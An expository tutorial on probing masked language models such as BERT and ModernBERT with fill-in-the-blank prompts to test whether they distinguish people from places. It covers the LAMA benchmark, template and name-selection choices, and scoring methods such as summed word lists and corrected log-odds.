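# Probing masked language models with fill-in-the-blank prompts about named entities

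## What a masked language model does with a blank

A masked language model learns to predict missing words from the words on both sides of the gap. Researchers can probe such a model without further training by giving it a cloze prompt, which is a sentence with a blank, and looking at which words it ranks as likely to fill the blank. For "Beethoven is a famous [MASK]", where [MASK] marks the blank, one would expect "composer", "musician" or "pianist" near the top of the list. If "Lisbon" replaces "Beethoven", one would expect "city" or "port". Only the name has changed, so any difference in the predictions comes from the name.

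A template is a sentence with an open slot for a name, such as "[X] is a famous [MASK]". The names that replace [X] refer to named entities, which are particular people, places, organisations or other things with proper names. With enough names and templates, the words the model predicts at the blank start to show whether it treats a person and a city as different kinds of thing, and whether it also separates a composer from a politician. Interpreting these predictions requires knowing roughly how the model gets from the sentence to its guess.

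### Learning from hidden words

The early experiments mostly used BERT, a model that Google researchers released in 2018. Most language models before it read from left to right and predicted the next word. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, wanted a network that uses the context on both sides of a word at once. In such a network with many layers, information about a word can pass to its neighbours and back, so the model can end up using the word to predict itself. They prevented this by removing the word from the input.

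The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in each passage at random. It replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with [MASK], swaps 10% for a random token and leaves 10% unchanged. The model has to predict the original token in all three cases. If the procedure picks "hairy" in Devlin and colleagues' example sentence "my dog is hairy", the model sees "my dog is [MASK]" 80% of the time, something like "my dog is apple" 10% of the time, and the original sentence 10% of the time.

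Training shows BERT a word instead of [MASK] at 20% of the selected positions because, in most applications, the model reads ordinary text with no [MASK] in it. A network trained to predict only at masks might handle ordinary words badly. Since any visible word might be a random replacement, training pushes the network to keep a usable representation of every word. Random words replace only 1.5% of all tokens, which Devlin and colleagues thought too few to harm the model.

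After each guess, the procedure takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce that number. Only the chosen tokens count towards the number. *Masked Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), points out that the other 85% of the text serves only as context. BERT trained on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, going through the text about 40 times. Wikipedia matters for names because an encyclopedia article usually opens by stating what kind of thing its subject is.

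A cloze prompt gives BERT the same task as its training did, so researchers don't need to add a classifier or show the model labelled examples first.

Masked models are now typically smaller and cheaper than models that predict the next word. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) describe them as the standard tool for searching and filtering large volumes of text, but found that their scores on such tasks level off after one to two trillion tokens of training, while next-word models keep improving. In matched comparisons summarised in *NeoMME* (2026), masked models are better at classification and retrieval, and next-word models are better at writing text.

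### Word pieces

BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, far fewer than English has words. Common words have their own entries, and BERT splits rarer words into pieces. For example, "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word.

A name that is split into several tokens causes little trouble, because its slot in the template can hold any number of them, and an unusual surname may take up three or four. But one [MASK] stands for exactly one token, so it can be filled by "city", which is a single token, but not by "flightless", which is split into pieces, however well that word would suit the sentence. An experimenter who expects a particular word at the blank has to check that the vocabulary contains it whole. BERT can also fill the blank with a fragment of a word. Its masking ignores word boundaries, so training sometimes hides only part of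 a word, and fragments like "##less" are candidates at every blank alongside whole words.

### From a vector to a probability for every word

The model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. BERT-base, the smaller of the two main versions, has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers per token, while BERT-large has 24 layers and uses 1,024. In each layer, the vector at every position takes in information from the vectors at all the other positions. By the last layer, the vector at the blank, *h*, depends on the whole sentence, including the name, so "Lisbon" can change the guess.

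The model then compares *h* with a vector *e(w)* that it holds for each vocabulary word *w*. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and adds an offset *b(w)* that stays the same whatever the sentence:

s(w) = h · e(w) + b(w)

The result is a score for each word. Scores can be negative and have no fixed scale, so a last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

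P(w) = exp(s(w)) / Σ exp(s(v))

Here exp(s) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power s, and the sum in the denominator runs over every word *v* in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary held only "city", "port" and "composer", with scores of 4, 3 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 20.1 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 75.7, gives probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01.

The full list of some 30,000 probabilities is the predicted distribution. Every word has a probability above zero, and the probabilities always add up to 1, so "port" can become less probable because "city" became more probable, even though the score for "port" has not changed. The ratio between two words' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. A word that scores one point higher than another is always about 2.7 times as probable.

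### Why nearby words carry the category

BERT is trained without labels marking Lisbon as a city, but text about cities mentions mayors and suburbs, while text about people mentions births and resignations. A model that has to restore "mayor" in "the [MASK] of Lisbon" will do better if its vector for "Lisbon" resembles its vectors for other cities. The linguist Zellig Harris set out this idea in 1954 as the distributional hypothesis, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Distributional Semantics* entry states as the claim that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts.

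In *Unsupervised Models for Named Entity Classification* (1999), Collins and Singer measured how well the words around a name show whether it refers to a person, an organisation or a location. They took names from nearly a million New York Times sentences and paired each with a nearby noun that describes it or leads up to it. For example, "Maury Cooper, a vice president at S.&P." yields "president", and "sewage plant in Georgia" yields "plant in". They supplied only seven rules, such as that New York is a location and that any name containing "Mr." is a person. The program used these rules to label a few names, noted which contexts went with which label, used those contexts to label more names, and repeated the process. It classified over 91% of the names correctly.

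By then the program had one set of rules that used only spelling and another that used only context. Both sets labeled 44,281 of the names, and their labels matched in 99.25% of cases. That figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the procedure seeks out rules that agree and because Collins and Singer had kept only sentences with one of two helpful grammatical structures. Still, a handful of hints was enough to recover the three categories from raw text, and BERT's training text contains 3.3 billion words.

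Person, location and organisation are coarse categories of entity. A fine attribute is a property that separates entities within one coarse category. For example, profession separates Beethoven from Bismarck, and being a capital separates Lisbon from Porto. Fine attributes are likely to be harder for a model. Composers and politicians are all born, marry, travel and die, so most of the words around their names are the same, and only a much smaller set, such as "symphony" and "re-elected", distinguishes them.

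### From Taylor's cloze test to LAMA

Fill-in-the-blank tests began with human readers. In 1953 Wilson L. Taylor proposed one as a measure of how readable a text is, because existing formulas counted features such as sentence length and ignored what the reader already knew. His procedure, described in *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing* (Špetla and Foltýnek, 2026), was to delete every nth word, ask people to restore the missing ones, and use the share of exact restorations as the passage's readability score. Taylor coined "cloze" from "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' term for the way the mind completes an unfinished shape. *Getting Closure on Cloze* (McKamey, 2006) quotes Taylor's example "Chickens cackle and ___ quack", where almost anyone will supply "ducks".

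Psychologists later borrowed the test to measure how predictable a word is. A word's cloze probability is the proportion of people who put it in the blank. If 90 of 100 readers write "ducks", its cloze probability is 0.9. Cloze probabilities are the human counterpart of a model's predicted distribution, but they are calculated from many people's answers, while a model produces the entire distribution in one pass.

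Researchers disagreed from early on about what a correct answer proves. In 1971 the psychologist John Carroll objected that people can fill in blanks correctly in meaningless passages as long as the grammatical cues are intact. McKamey gave 48 second-language students nine tests. Their grammar and reading scores predicted their cloze results, but their scores on tests of non-verbal closure, the ability Taylor had named the procedure after, did not.

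*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) used cloze tests to measure how many facts language models store. Its benchmark, LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), starts from three-part facts such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). For each relation, the researchers wrote one template by hand, then filled in the subject and masked the object, as in "Dante was born in [MASK]". They say a model "knows" a fact if it correctly predicts the missing object.

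To keep the test simple, the answer must be a single token, and every model chooses from the same list of about 21,000 tokens that all the compared models have in common. The list is shared because a longer one makes it harder for a model to rank the right answer first. When a question has several right answers, such as the countries that border France, the scoring ignores the others when it ranks the one being tested.

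The main score is precision at 1 (P@1), the share of prompts for which the most probable word is the correct answer. The largest part of LAMA holds 34,039 facts from the database Wikidata, covering 41 relations that range from capital cities to occupations. BERT-large scored 32.3% there, averaged over the relations. A conventional program that extracts facts from text scored 33.8%, but Petroni and colleagues gave it the sentences that state the facts and matched the names for it. BERT-large came that close without training for the task, which was a striking result in 2019.

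BERT-large's accuracy varied widely by relation. It reached 74.5% on relations that pair one subject with one object, such as a country and its capital, and 24.3% on those where both sides can have many partners. On a separate set covering only place of birth, date of birth and place of death, it scored 10.5%. Always giving the most common answer for each relation, without looking at the subject, scores 22.0% on the Wikidata facts, about two thirds of BERT-large's average.

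Petroni and colleagues treated their scores as a lower bound, since a different wording might have elicited a fact that their template missed. They also acknowledged that BERT might have learned which words occur together without understanding the sentences. Later experiments, collected in the review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), examined that second possibility closely. The format has remained in use longer than the models it was built for. Newer probes also cover next-word models by checking which of several complete statements a model assigns the highest probability. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) describes one such probe.

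Wrong answers on LAMA are as useful as right ones for studying whether a model predicts the right category of word. For the prompt "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in [MASK]", the right answer is Florence. BERT-large's top five predictions were Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna. Rome and Florence each had a probability of about 0.17, and the five together had about 0.65. Because Rome ranked first, the model does not count as knowing the fact, but all five predictions were Italian cities. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large's predictions were generally of the right type even when they were wrong. The phrase "was born in" calls for a place or a date whoever the subject is, so that part of the pattern does not depend on Conti. The preference for Italian cities can only have come from his name, though a reader who had never heard of the composer could have guessed the country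 from the spelling.

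## Choosing the model, the blank and the entities

BERT's guesses about Conti's birthplace depended on both the wording of the prompt and the name. To isolate the name's effect, an experimenter has to choose the model, the position of the blank and the names so that other influences on the answer are as small as possible.

### Cased, uncased and newer models

Google released BERT in two forms. The uncased form converts text to lower case and strips accents, so "John Smith" becomes "john smith". The cased form keeps capitals and accents. Google's release notes, copied in *预先训练的模型*, recommend the uncased form unless capitals matter for the task, and mention named entity recognition (finding and classifying names in text) as a task where they do. A study of names should also use the cased form, because it distinguishes Turkey from turkey and Bill from bill. A capital letter does signal that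 a word is a name, but names of people and places both have one, so it can't explain a difference between the two.

RoBERTa, a 2019 retraining of BERT's design on more text, is the usual alternative to BERT. Davody, Adelani and colleagues (2022), in *TOKEN is a MASK*, compared the two, along with XLNet and GPT-2, on names from news articles. They gave each model the original sentence followed by a short template, such as "I would like to visit Munich next week. Munich is a [MASK]", and used the predicted words to label the name as a person, location or organisation, without any further training. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the labels given that are right) and recall (the share of the right labels found). BERT and RoBERTa performed about equally well, at 60% and 59%, while XLNet, whose training is between masked and next-word prediction, scored 49% and the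 next-word model GPT-2 scored 36%.

Masked language models differ in how they split names into pieces. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) points out that "Nancy" is one piece for BERT but two, "N" and "ancy", for RoBERTa. An experimenter who has matched names by number of pieces for one model has to match them again for the next.

*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, which has a new vocabulary of 50,368 entries. It was trained on 2 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, with 30% of tokens hidden instead of BERT's 15%. The base version has 149 million parameters and the large one 395 million, so both run on ordinary hardware.

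Changing the vocabulary also affects the probabilities of words at the blank. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) found that a string gets significantly more probability when it is a single token in the vocabulary than when it is split, and that the gap grows during training. The experiments used fairly small English models. Still, comparing two names within one model is safer than comparing the probability of "city" across two models.

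ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3 don't suit this experiment because their main networks learned to detect which words in a passage another network had replaced, and so give no probabilities for a blank. UltraBERT produces these probabilities, but Park and colleagues built it with two output layers, one for text with 5% of the tokens hidden and one for text with 50% hidden. A ten-token template with one blank has 10% of its tokens hidden, which is closer to the 5% condition.

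Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, trained ModernBERT-large further on 20 million questions with one-token answers. The resulting model could classify text through a single blank without training on the task at hand, though the same recipe worked noticeably less well on RoBERTa-large. The tuned model is a useful classifier, but the untuned version is the right one for studying what a model learns from predicting hidden words alone, because the tuned model's answers no longer show this.

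A sensible plan is to start with cased BERT-base, since most published results can be compared with it, and then repeat the test on untuned ModernBERT. A larger model is not necessarily better. Dai, Song and Wang (2021) also tried BERT-large and RoBERTa for *Ultra-Fine Entity Typing with Weak Supervision from a Masked Language Model* and got no improvement over BERT-base.

### Why next-word models need a different test

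Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, set next-word and masked training side by side. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the two kinds of model estimate:

Next-word model: P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Masked model: P(xᵢ | all visible tokens, on both sides)

In a next-word model, each position uses information only from itself and the positions to its left. Given the prompt "In late 2015, [MASK] such as Leonardo DiCaprio starred in The Revenant", a next-word model has processed only "In late 2015," when it reaches the blank, so it would make the same predictions there whatever name followed.

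GPT-2's blank therefore has to come last, so Davody and colleagues ended its prompt at "Munich is a". BERT's prompt has a full stop after the blank, so the predicted word has to complete the sentence, while GPT-2 can reasonably continue with "beautiful" and put the noun later. This difference probably explains some of GPT-2's low score. Comparing the probabilities of complete sentences avoids the problem but takes one run per candidate word, whereas BERT scores its entire vocabulary in one run.

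The restriction affects how one can question a next-word model, but reveals little about what the model has learned. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained 38 models under matched conditions and then tuned them on standard tasks. The next-word models matched the masked ones at labelling individual tokens, which included recognising names, and clearly beat them at one size. Researchers can use the Ettin family to compare the two kinds of model on names. According to *NeoMME*, Ettin pairs masked and next-word models of the same shape, trained on the same data in the same order.

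Since 2025 there have also been large models that fill blanks, called masked diffusion language models. They learn to restore text with anything from none to all of its tokens hidden, and they use the words on both sides of a blank. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, tested two of them, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on masked facts. In LLaDA-8B they hid both the subject and the object of a fact, so the cue for the answer was missing. They then copied in internal states from a run with the subject visible to see which ones restored the answer's probability. Restoring the first nine layers brought back about 94% of it, and nearly all of the effect was at the position of the subject's name. Connections that carry the wording of the relation into that position were enough for 84% of the first attention layer's contribution.

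In these models, the vector for a name depends on the surrounding template almost from the first layer. Guo and colleagues did not test BERT, but it also uses both sides of the sentence, so their result is a good reason to try any name in several templates. Their prompts were about facts, and apparently no one has tested whether diffusion models also sort names into people, places and organisations at a blank.

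### A category noun after the name

The simplest template is "[X] is a [MASK]". For the Munich prompt above, BERT-large's top five words were "city", "success", "democracy", "capital" and "dream", with "city" at a probability of 0.43. The answer is easy to interpret because the blank calls for a label. Next-word models can also take a version of this prompt.

This template has known weaknesses. Hanna and Mareček (2021), in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, tested uncased BERT-base on 863 everyday nouns with 25 category labels, such as "fruit" for "apple". Precision at 1 was 30.3%. BERT often predicted the noun itself, as in "an apple is an apple", and removing these repeats raised precision to 38.7%.

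The article "a" causes a bigger problem. It makes every word that starts with a vowel unlikely, so BERT failed to produce "animal" and "instrument". In a study of names, it would also make "actor", "author", "island" and "organisation" less likely. The wording "is a type of [MASK]" avoids the article, but it is rarer in ordinary text and scored just 16.2%.

Hanna and Mareček also averaged the predictions for "is a", "is an" and "is a type of". This did no better than "is a" alone when only the one official label counted as correct. They then used a looser measure that accepts any broader term listed in WordNet, a database of word meanings. With repeats removed, the average scored 53.0% against 46.6% for "is a", because words such as "animal" could rank first in the average. "My favorite [MASK] is [X]" needs no article before the blank and scored 35.7%.

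### List patterns

A list pattern puts the blank where a text would name a class before or after giving examples of it. In 1992, the computer scientist Marti Hearst proposed searching text for phrases that pair a class with its examples, to learn which things belong to which class. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) gives the example "singers such as Bob Dylan, Elvis Presley and Frank Sinatra", which shows that all three are singers. Replacing "singers" with a blank turns this phrase into a cloze prompt.

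On Hanna and Mareček's nouns, "a [MASK], such as [X]" scored 48.3%, well ahead of "[X] is a [MASK]". But the "such as" pattern also allows words that aren't classes. For city names, BERT often predicted "few", as in "a few, such as Minneapolis". On a second set of 1,500 words, many of them specific people and places, "few" was among the top 15 predictions for 438 of them. The official labels also marked some right answers as wrong. After checking by hand a sample of the answers marked wrong, Hanna and Mareček estimated the true precision at about 66% for "such as" and 76% for "My favorite", which reverses their order.

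Dai and colleagues tested list patterns most thoroughly. They inserted the patterns into real sentences to generate labels for training a classifier. Their dataset has 10,331 possible types, from "person" to "passenger", and covers pronouns and ordinary noun phrases as well as names. For "In late 2015, [MASK] such as Leonardo DiCaprio starred in The Revenant", cased BERT-base predicted "actors", "stars", "actor", "directors" and "filmmakers". Dai and colleagues changed plurals to singulars, dropped any word that wasn't among the dataset's types, and kept the ten most probable of the rest.

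They tested 63 patterns on about 2,000 human-labelled examples. In the table, [X] stands for the name or phrase to be labelled.

| Pattern | F1 |
|---|---|
| [X] and any other [MASK] | 25.3 |
| [X] and some other [MASK] | 24.8 |
| [MASK] such as [X] | 20.7 |
| such [MASK] as [X] | 18.1 |
| [MASK] including [X] | 17.4 |
| [MASK] especially [X] | 11.5 |

These scores look low partly because annotators gave each example 5.4 labels on average, so a method that always offers ten gets nearly half of them wrong even if it finds every correct one. The differences between patterns are more informative. BERT's F1 with the best pattern was more than twice its F1 with the worst, though all six patterns express the same relation.

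The best pattern also changed with the phrase. In a sentence about a governor who "has won some very tough elections", putting "[MASK] such as" before the word "He" gave "person", "election", "time", "thing" and "leader". "He and any other [MASK]" did much better, giving "candidate", "politician", "man", "person" and "governor". For the Al Merreikh Stadium, "such as" did better, giving "venue", "place", "facility", "location" and "area", while "and any other" gave "venue" and "stadium" but also "game", "match" and "time".

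Dai and colleagues therefore chose a pattern separately for each phrase, taking the one whose labels overlapped most with the output of a classifier they had already trained. Combining patterns raised F1 from 25.3 to 27.4 with two patterns and 27.9 with three, and no further pattern added more than 0.7 points. A new classifier trained on the resulting labels reached 49.1 on the test set, against 44.8 for the best earlier system. Choosing patterns with a trained classifier would defeat the purpose of probing, though, because the results would partly reflect what the classifier knows. It is better to fix two or three patterns in advance and report the results for each.

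A single blank also limits the possible labels. BERT's vocabulary contains about 92% of the labels that people used in this dataset, and the rest include types of more than one word, such as "football player". Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Empower Entity Set Expansion via Language Model Probing*, generated some labels of this kind by adding the model's answer back into the prompt. They put three names into one prompt, as in "[MASK] such as China, India, and Japan", and took a likely answer such as "countries". They then used "[MASK] countries such as China, India, and Japan" and got "Asian countries". They repeated this with randomly chosen names and patterns to avoid depending on one wording.

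Using several names in one prompt makes the class clearer. In Hanna and Mareček's test, adding a second noun of the same class in "So is a(n) …" raised precision from 30.3% to 51.7%. But if "[MASK] such as Munich and Paris" produces "cities", the prediction may depend on Paris alone, so a prompt meant to test Munich should contain no other name.

### An ordinary word beside the name

The blank can also replace a verb, adjective or object near the name. In "[X] was [MASK] in 1950", one would expect "born" or "elected" for a person and "founded" or "rebuilt" for a city. These prompts show which words a model associates with the name in use, without requiring the model to name a category. Collins and Singer's program drew the same kind of evidence from newspaper text.

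Adjectives work in a similar way and can pick up finer differences. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, placed first names in settings such as a fellowship application and measured the probability next-word models gave to words such as "excellent", "promising" and "lacking".

This kind of blank is harder to score than a category noun, because it has no single right answer and many likely fillers, such as "seen" or "mentioned", suit people and places equally well. But its results are also harder to explain away as a memorised phrase like "Munich is a city". If a difference between people and places shows up in all three kinds of blank, it is unlikely to come from one turn of phrase.

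### Clues in the grammar

Wherever the blank is, the words around it can reveal the entity's category without the name. In "[X], who was a [MASK]", the word "who" marks X as a person, so "politician" would be a likely answer even for an invented name. Similarly, "In [X]" suggests a place or a date, and "[X] and her [MASK]" suggests a woman. An experimenter comparing people with places should use only templates that read naturally with both. Templates with "is" also need singular names, so it's best to leave out the Alps and the Balkans. The experimenter can later check for these cues by hiding the name as well and seeing what the model predicts from the rest of the prompt.

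A full stop should follow a blank at the end of a sentence. Without it, the model may well predict the missing punctuation instead of a word.

### Choosing the names

A result for one name may be peculiar to that name. *What's in a Name?* (2020) replaced names in test sentences with others of the same type. For a BERT model tuned to work out which expressions in a document refer to the same person, only 13% of documents kept the same predictions through up to 50 replacements, and F1 ranged from 61 with the least favourable names to 88 with the most favourable. The score of a model tuned to answer questions about a passage barely changed, falling from 82.0 to 81.9. How much the name matters therefore seems to depend on the task, and averaging out the effect of odd names requires testing many names.

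The groups of names being compared need to match in the number of pieces the tokenizer splits each name into. BERT splits "Tobey" into "To" and "##bey", and the first piece is also a common preposition. *What's in a Name?* found that the number of pieces made no significant difference to accuracy in correcting grammar, but An and Rudinger found a strong effect using a more sensitive measure. They tuned BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about social situations, put 686 first names into the questions, and recorded which words in the wrong answers tended to mislead the model for each name. From these records alone, they could nearly always tell which of two groups a name belonged to, even when the groups had the same race and gender and differed only in number of pieces. Guessing would be right half the time. The effect was weaker in RoBERTa and GPT-2.

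Entities must also match in frequency, which is related to the number of pieces because vocabularies tend to hold common words whole. Nayeem and Rafiei checked almost half a million first names from Florida voter records against 12 vocabularies and found that only 4,052 were single pieces in all of them. They built 200 pairs of names, each with one whole name and one that splits into two or three pieces. Within a pair, the names matched on frequency, length in letters and the group of people who typically bear them. They could not match how often a model had seen each name in training, because usually only the developer knows this. For BERT, counting a name's occurrences in Wikipedia gives a reasonable estimate, because much of its training text came from there.

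Names that belong to both categories, such as Washington, Lincoln, Florence, Victoria and Bismarck (a chancellor and the capital of North Dakota), would blur the comparison. A famous person can also skew a model's predictions for a common first name. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, found that language models continue "Donald is a" very differently from the same phrase with other names, and often more negatively. This is less of a problem with surnames such as Merkel, where the experimenter means the famous person. Single surnames also avoid the pattern of first name plus surname, which would mark a person by its form alone. Other spelling cues need a separate check.

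The remaining decision is whether to put a context sentence before the template. Hanna and Mareček's result rose from 30.3% to 42.5% when they added a handwritten sentence, such as one saying that the flower smells nice, though they acknowledged that these sentences may have hinted at the answer. Sentences taken automatically from a text collection did not help (29.7%), because BERT often continued the passage instead of naming a category.

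The same risk applies to names. After "I would like to visit Munich next week", BERT can predict "city" from the context, whatever it has learned about Munich. Context is useful for labeling names in running text, which was the aim of Davody and colleagues and of Dai and colleagues, whose method can label DiCaprio a "passenger" in a sentence about a plane. To measure what the name itself contributes, the main test should leave context out. If an ambiguous name needs context, the sentence should be neutral and the same for every name, for example "The article mentions [X]."

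### A design for comparing people with places

The sizes below are reasonable starting points rather than established minimums.

| Choice | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Cased BERT-base, then untuned ModernBERT-base | The first allows comparison with published work, the second tests whether the result holds for newer models |
| Names | 100 people and 100 places, one word each, such as Merkel and Munich | Averages out unusual names |
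| Matching | Pair each person with a place that has the same number of pieces and a similar count in Wikipedia; redo the pairs for each model | Neither length nor familiarity can then explain a difference |
| Names to leave out | Washington, Florence, the Alps | Double meanings and plurals |
| Category noun | "[X] is a [MASK]." and "[X] is an [MASK]." | Allows labels that start with a vowel |
| List pattern | "They wrote about [MASK] such as [X]." | Calls for a class name without an article |
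| Neighbouring word | "[X] was [MASK] in 1950." | Shows how the name is used without calling for a label |
| Context sentence | None | Keeps the name as the only thing that changes |
| Order of work | Adjust the templates on 50 pairs, report results on the other 50 | Prevents choosing wording that happens to suit the test names |

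## Turning predicted words into category scores

Running 200 names through one template produces 200 lists of about 30,000 probabilities each. To compare the names, an experimenter has to reduce each list to a single score, and the choice of scoring method can change the result. The scores below all start from P(w | x), the probability the model gives to word *w* at the blank when name *x* is in the template. Most also need a category word list, the set of words that count as evidence for a given category.

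### The most probable listed word

The simplest rule takes the most probable word that appears on any list and assigns the name to that list's category:

top(c, x) = the largest P(w | x) among the words *w* on list *c*

category(x) = the *c* with the largest top(c, x)

Davody and colleagues used this rule. Their location list was "location", "city", "country", "region", "area", "province", "state" and "town", and their person list was "person", "man", "woman", "boy", "girl", "human", "someone" and "kid". BERT-large's top word for Munich was "city", so the rule labelled Munich a location. They had first tried using only the category labels, such as "location" and "person", but this worked poorly, and they suspected that such abstract words rarely appear in sentences like "Munich is a …".

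They wrote their lists by hand, but suggest that lists could also be built by collecting the words the model predicts for names whose category is known, or by finding words with similar vectors. An experimenter who collects the model's predictions should use the names set aside for adjusting the templates. Any list also needs checking against the template, since a word such as "someone" hardly fits after "is a".

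The rule uses only one word per category. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for some name the model gives "city" a probability of 0.10, the other seven place words 0.002 each, and "man", "woman" and "person" 0.06 each. The rule labels the name a place because "city" is the top word, even though the person words have a higher total probability (0.18) than the place words (0.114).

### Adding up each list

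Summing uses all the words:

sum(c, x) = Σ P(w | x), over the words *w* on list *c*

Work on entity types commonly scores a category by combining the probabilities of several related words. *Few-Shot Fine-Grained Entity Typing with Automatic Label Interpretation and Instance Generation* (2022) scores the type "company" by adding the probabilities of words such as "business", "corporation", "subsidiary" and "firm". *Prototypical Verbalizer for Prompt-based Few-shot Tuning* (2022) gives the general form, in which a function combines the listed words' probabilities into one score. This function can be the sum or the maximum, for example.

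The main argument for summing comes from *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021). They asked language models what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". The right answer is "whirlpool bath", but models also assign probability to answers that aren't listed, and much of it goes to "bathtub". The right idea can therefore have a high total probability even when its listed wording has little. As a result, comparing single wordings favours ideas with few synonyms.

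If BERT puts most of its probability on "city" for places but divides it among "man", "singer", "actor" and "writer" for people, scoring each category by its most probable word will favour places. Summing the probabilities of a category's words fixes this, but only for words on the list. For a test of people against places, the person list should include common professions, or the person scores of famous people will be too low.

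*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows that the probability on unlisted answers can't change which listed answer ranks first if it is smaller than the gap between the best and second-best answers. Even if all of it went to the second-best answer, that answer would still be behind. In the paper's example, "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, so adding the remaining 0.10 to "puddle" brings it only to 0.45.

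A cloze prompt will often fail this test, because BERT can fill the blank with "success" or "dream" as well as with a category noun. The total probability of all the listed words is therefore worth reporting next to any score. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) uses such a total to judge templates like "[MASK] works as a" followed by a profession, where the blank should hold "he" or "she". A low P(he) + P(she) indicates an unnatural template.

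Summing over the words in each category can also bias the scores. A list of 40 place words will tend to outscore a list of ten person words regardless of the name, and the template may favour one list even before a name is added.

### Log-odds with the prompt's share removed

The odds of person words against place words are the ratio of the two sums. Taking the logarithm makes the scale symmetric, so that zero means equal and a name three times as likely to get person words scores as far above zero as the reverse case scores below it:

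logodds(x) = ln( sum(person, x) / sum(place, x) )

Like the ratio of any two words' probabilities, this one doesn't change if only an unlisted word such as "success" gets a higher score.

The prompt's own preference is still in there. To remove it, the experimenter hides the name as well, as in "[MASK] is a [MASK].", and reads the model's predictions at the second blank only. This gives the prompt-only distribution, and the same calculation on it gives a baseline, logodds(∅), to subtract:

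corrected(x) = logodds(x) − logodds(∅)

A name split into two tokens must be replaced with two [MASK] tokens to keep the sentence the same length, so names of different lengths may have slightly different baselines.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a template gives the following sums for a well-known person's surname, for Munich, for an obscure name, and with the name hidden:

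| In the slot | Person words | Place words | Log-odds | Corrected log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known person | 0.12 | 0.01 | 2.48 | 1.79 |
| Munich | 0.02 | 0.50 | −3.22 | −3.91 |
| Obscure name | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Name hidden | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0 |

With the name hidden, person words are twice as likely as place words, so the log odds are ln 2, or 0.69. The known person's name raises the odds from 2 to 12, a sixfold increase, and "Munich" lowers them to 0.04, a fiftyfold decrease. Both names stay in the same category after the correction.

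The obscure name's raw score of 0.41 means that person words beat place words by three to two. But the prompt alone favoured person words by two to one, so the name moved the prediction slightly towards places. The whole change is a rise in the probability of place words from 0.03 to 0.04, which is too small to show that the model takes the name for a place. A corrected score this close to zero is better read as no evidence that the model has a category for the name.

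The unlisted-words test is strict for these examples. For Munich, words outside both lists account for 0.48 of the probability, which equals the gap between the two category sums, so the categories would tie if every unlisted word were really a person word. For the known person, the unlisted share is 0.87 and the gap is only 0.11, so that result depends heavily on what the lists contain.

Earlier research on gender bias used a similar correction. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (Kurita, Vyas and colleagues, 2019) takes the probability of "he" in "[MASK] is a programmer", divides it by the probability of "he" in "[MASK] is a [MASK]", and takes the logarithm. It does the same for "she" and subtracts one result from the other. Replacing the two pronouns with word lists gives the corrected log-odds.

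They compared their score with an established test that measures how close words' vectors are to one another. On BERT, the vector test showed no significant association in any of five categories, such as men with careers and women with family, while their score showed significant associations in all five. The comparison is imperfect because they also replaced many of the original test words with simpler ones, such as "he" and "she", to keep the sentences grammatical. Still, it suggests that scoring the words predicted for a blank can detect associations that comparing vectors misses.

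Holtzman and colleagues proposed nearly the same correction to deal with synonyms. They divide an answer's probability after the full question by its probability after a short neutral prompt. For "The bar closed because", the neutral prompt is just "because". A rare wording such as "whirlpool bath" is improbable after both prompts, so its rarity cancels out. This score was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of 16 test sets, depending on the size of the GPT-2 or GPT-3 model. It raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 85.2% to 89.2% on a test of causes and effects, but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on a test that asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage.

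Wiegreffe and colleagues later tested the correction on six models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. It helped when the prompt didn't list the possible answers, but generally hurt models that did better when the prompt listed them. Cloze prompts list no answers, so they resemble the case where the correction helped, although all of these experiments used models that write text from left to right. Wiegreffe and colleagues also note that an answer that suits many questions gets an artificially low corrected score. In the invented example those answers are the person words, so it's best to report the raw and corrected log-odds together. The correction matters most when a template can produce a plausible category with no name in it.

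### Comparing two names directly

Category lists include only the words the experimenter thought of. The alternative is to compare the two names' predictions word by word. A well-known demonstration is Adam Pearce's 2021 interactive essay for Google PAIR, *What Have Language Models Learned?*, which lets readers edit a sentence and see the probabilities change in a version of BERT-large.

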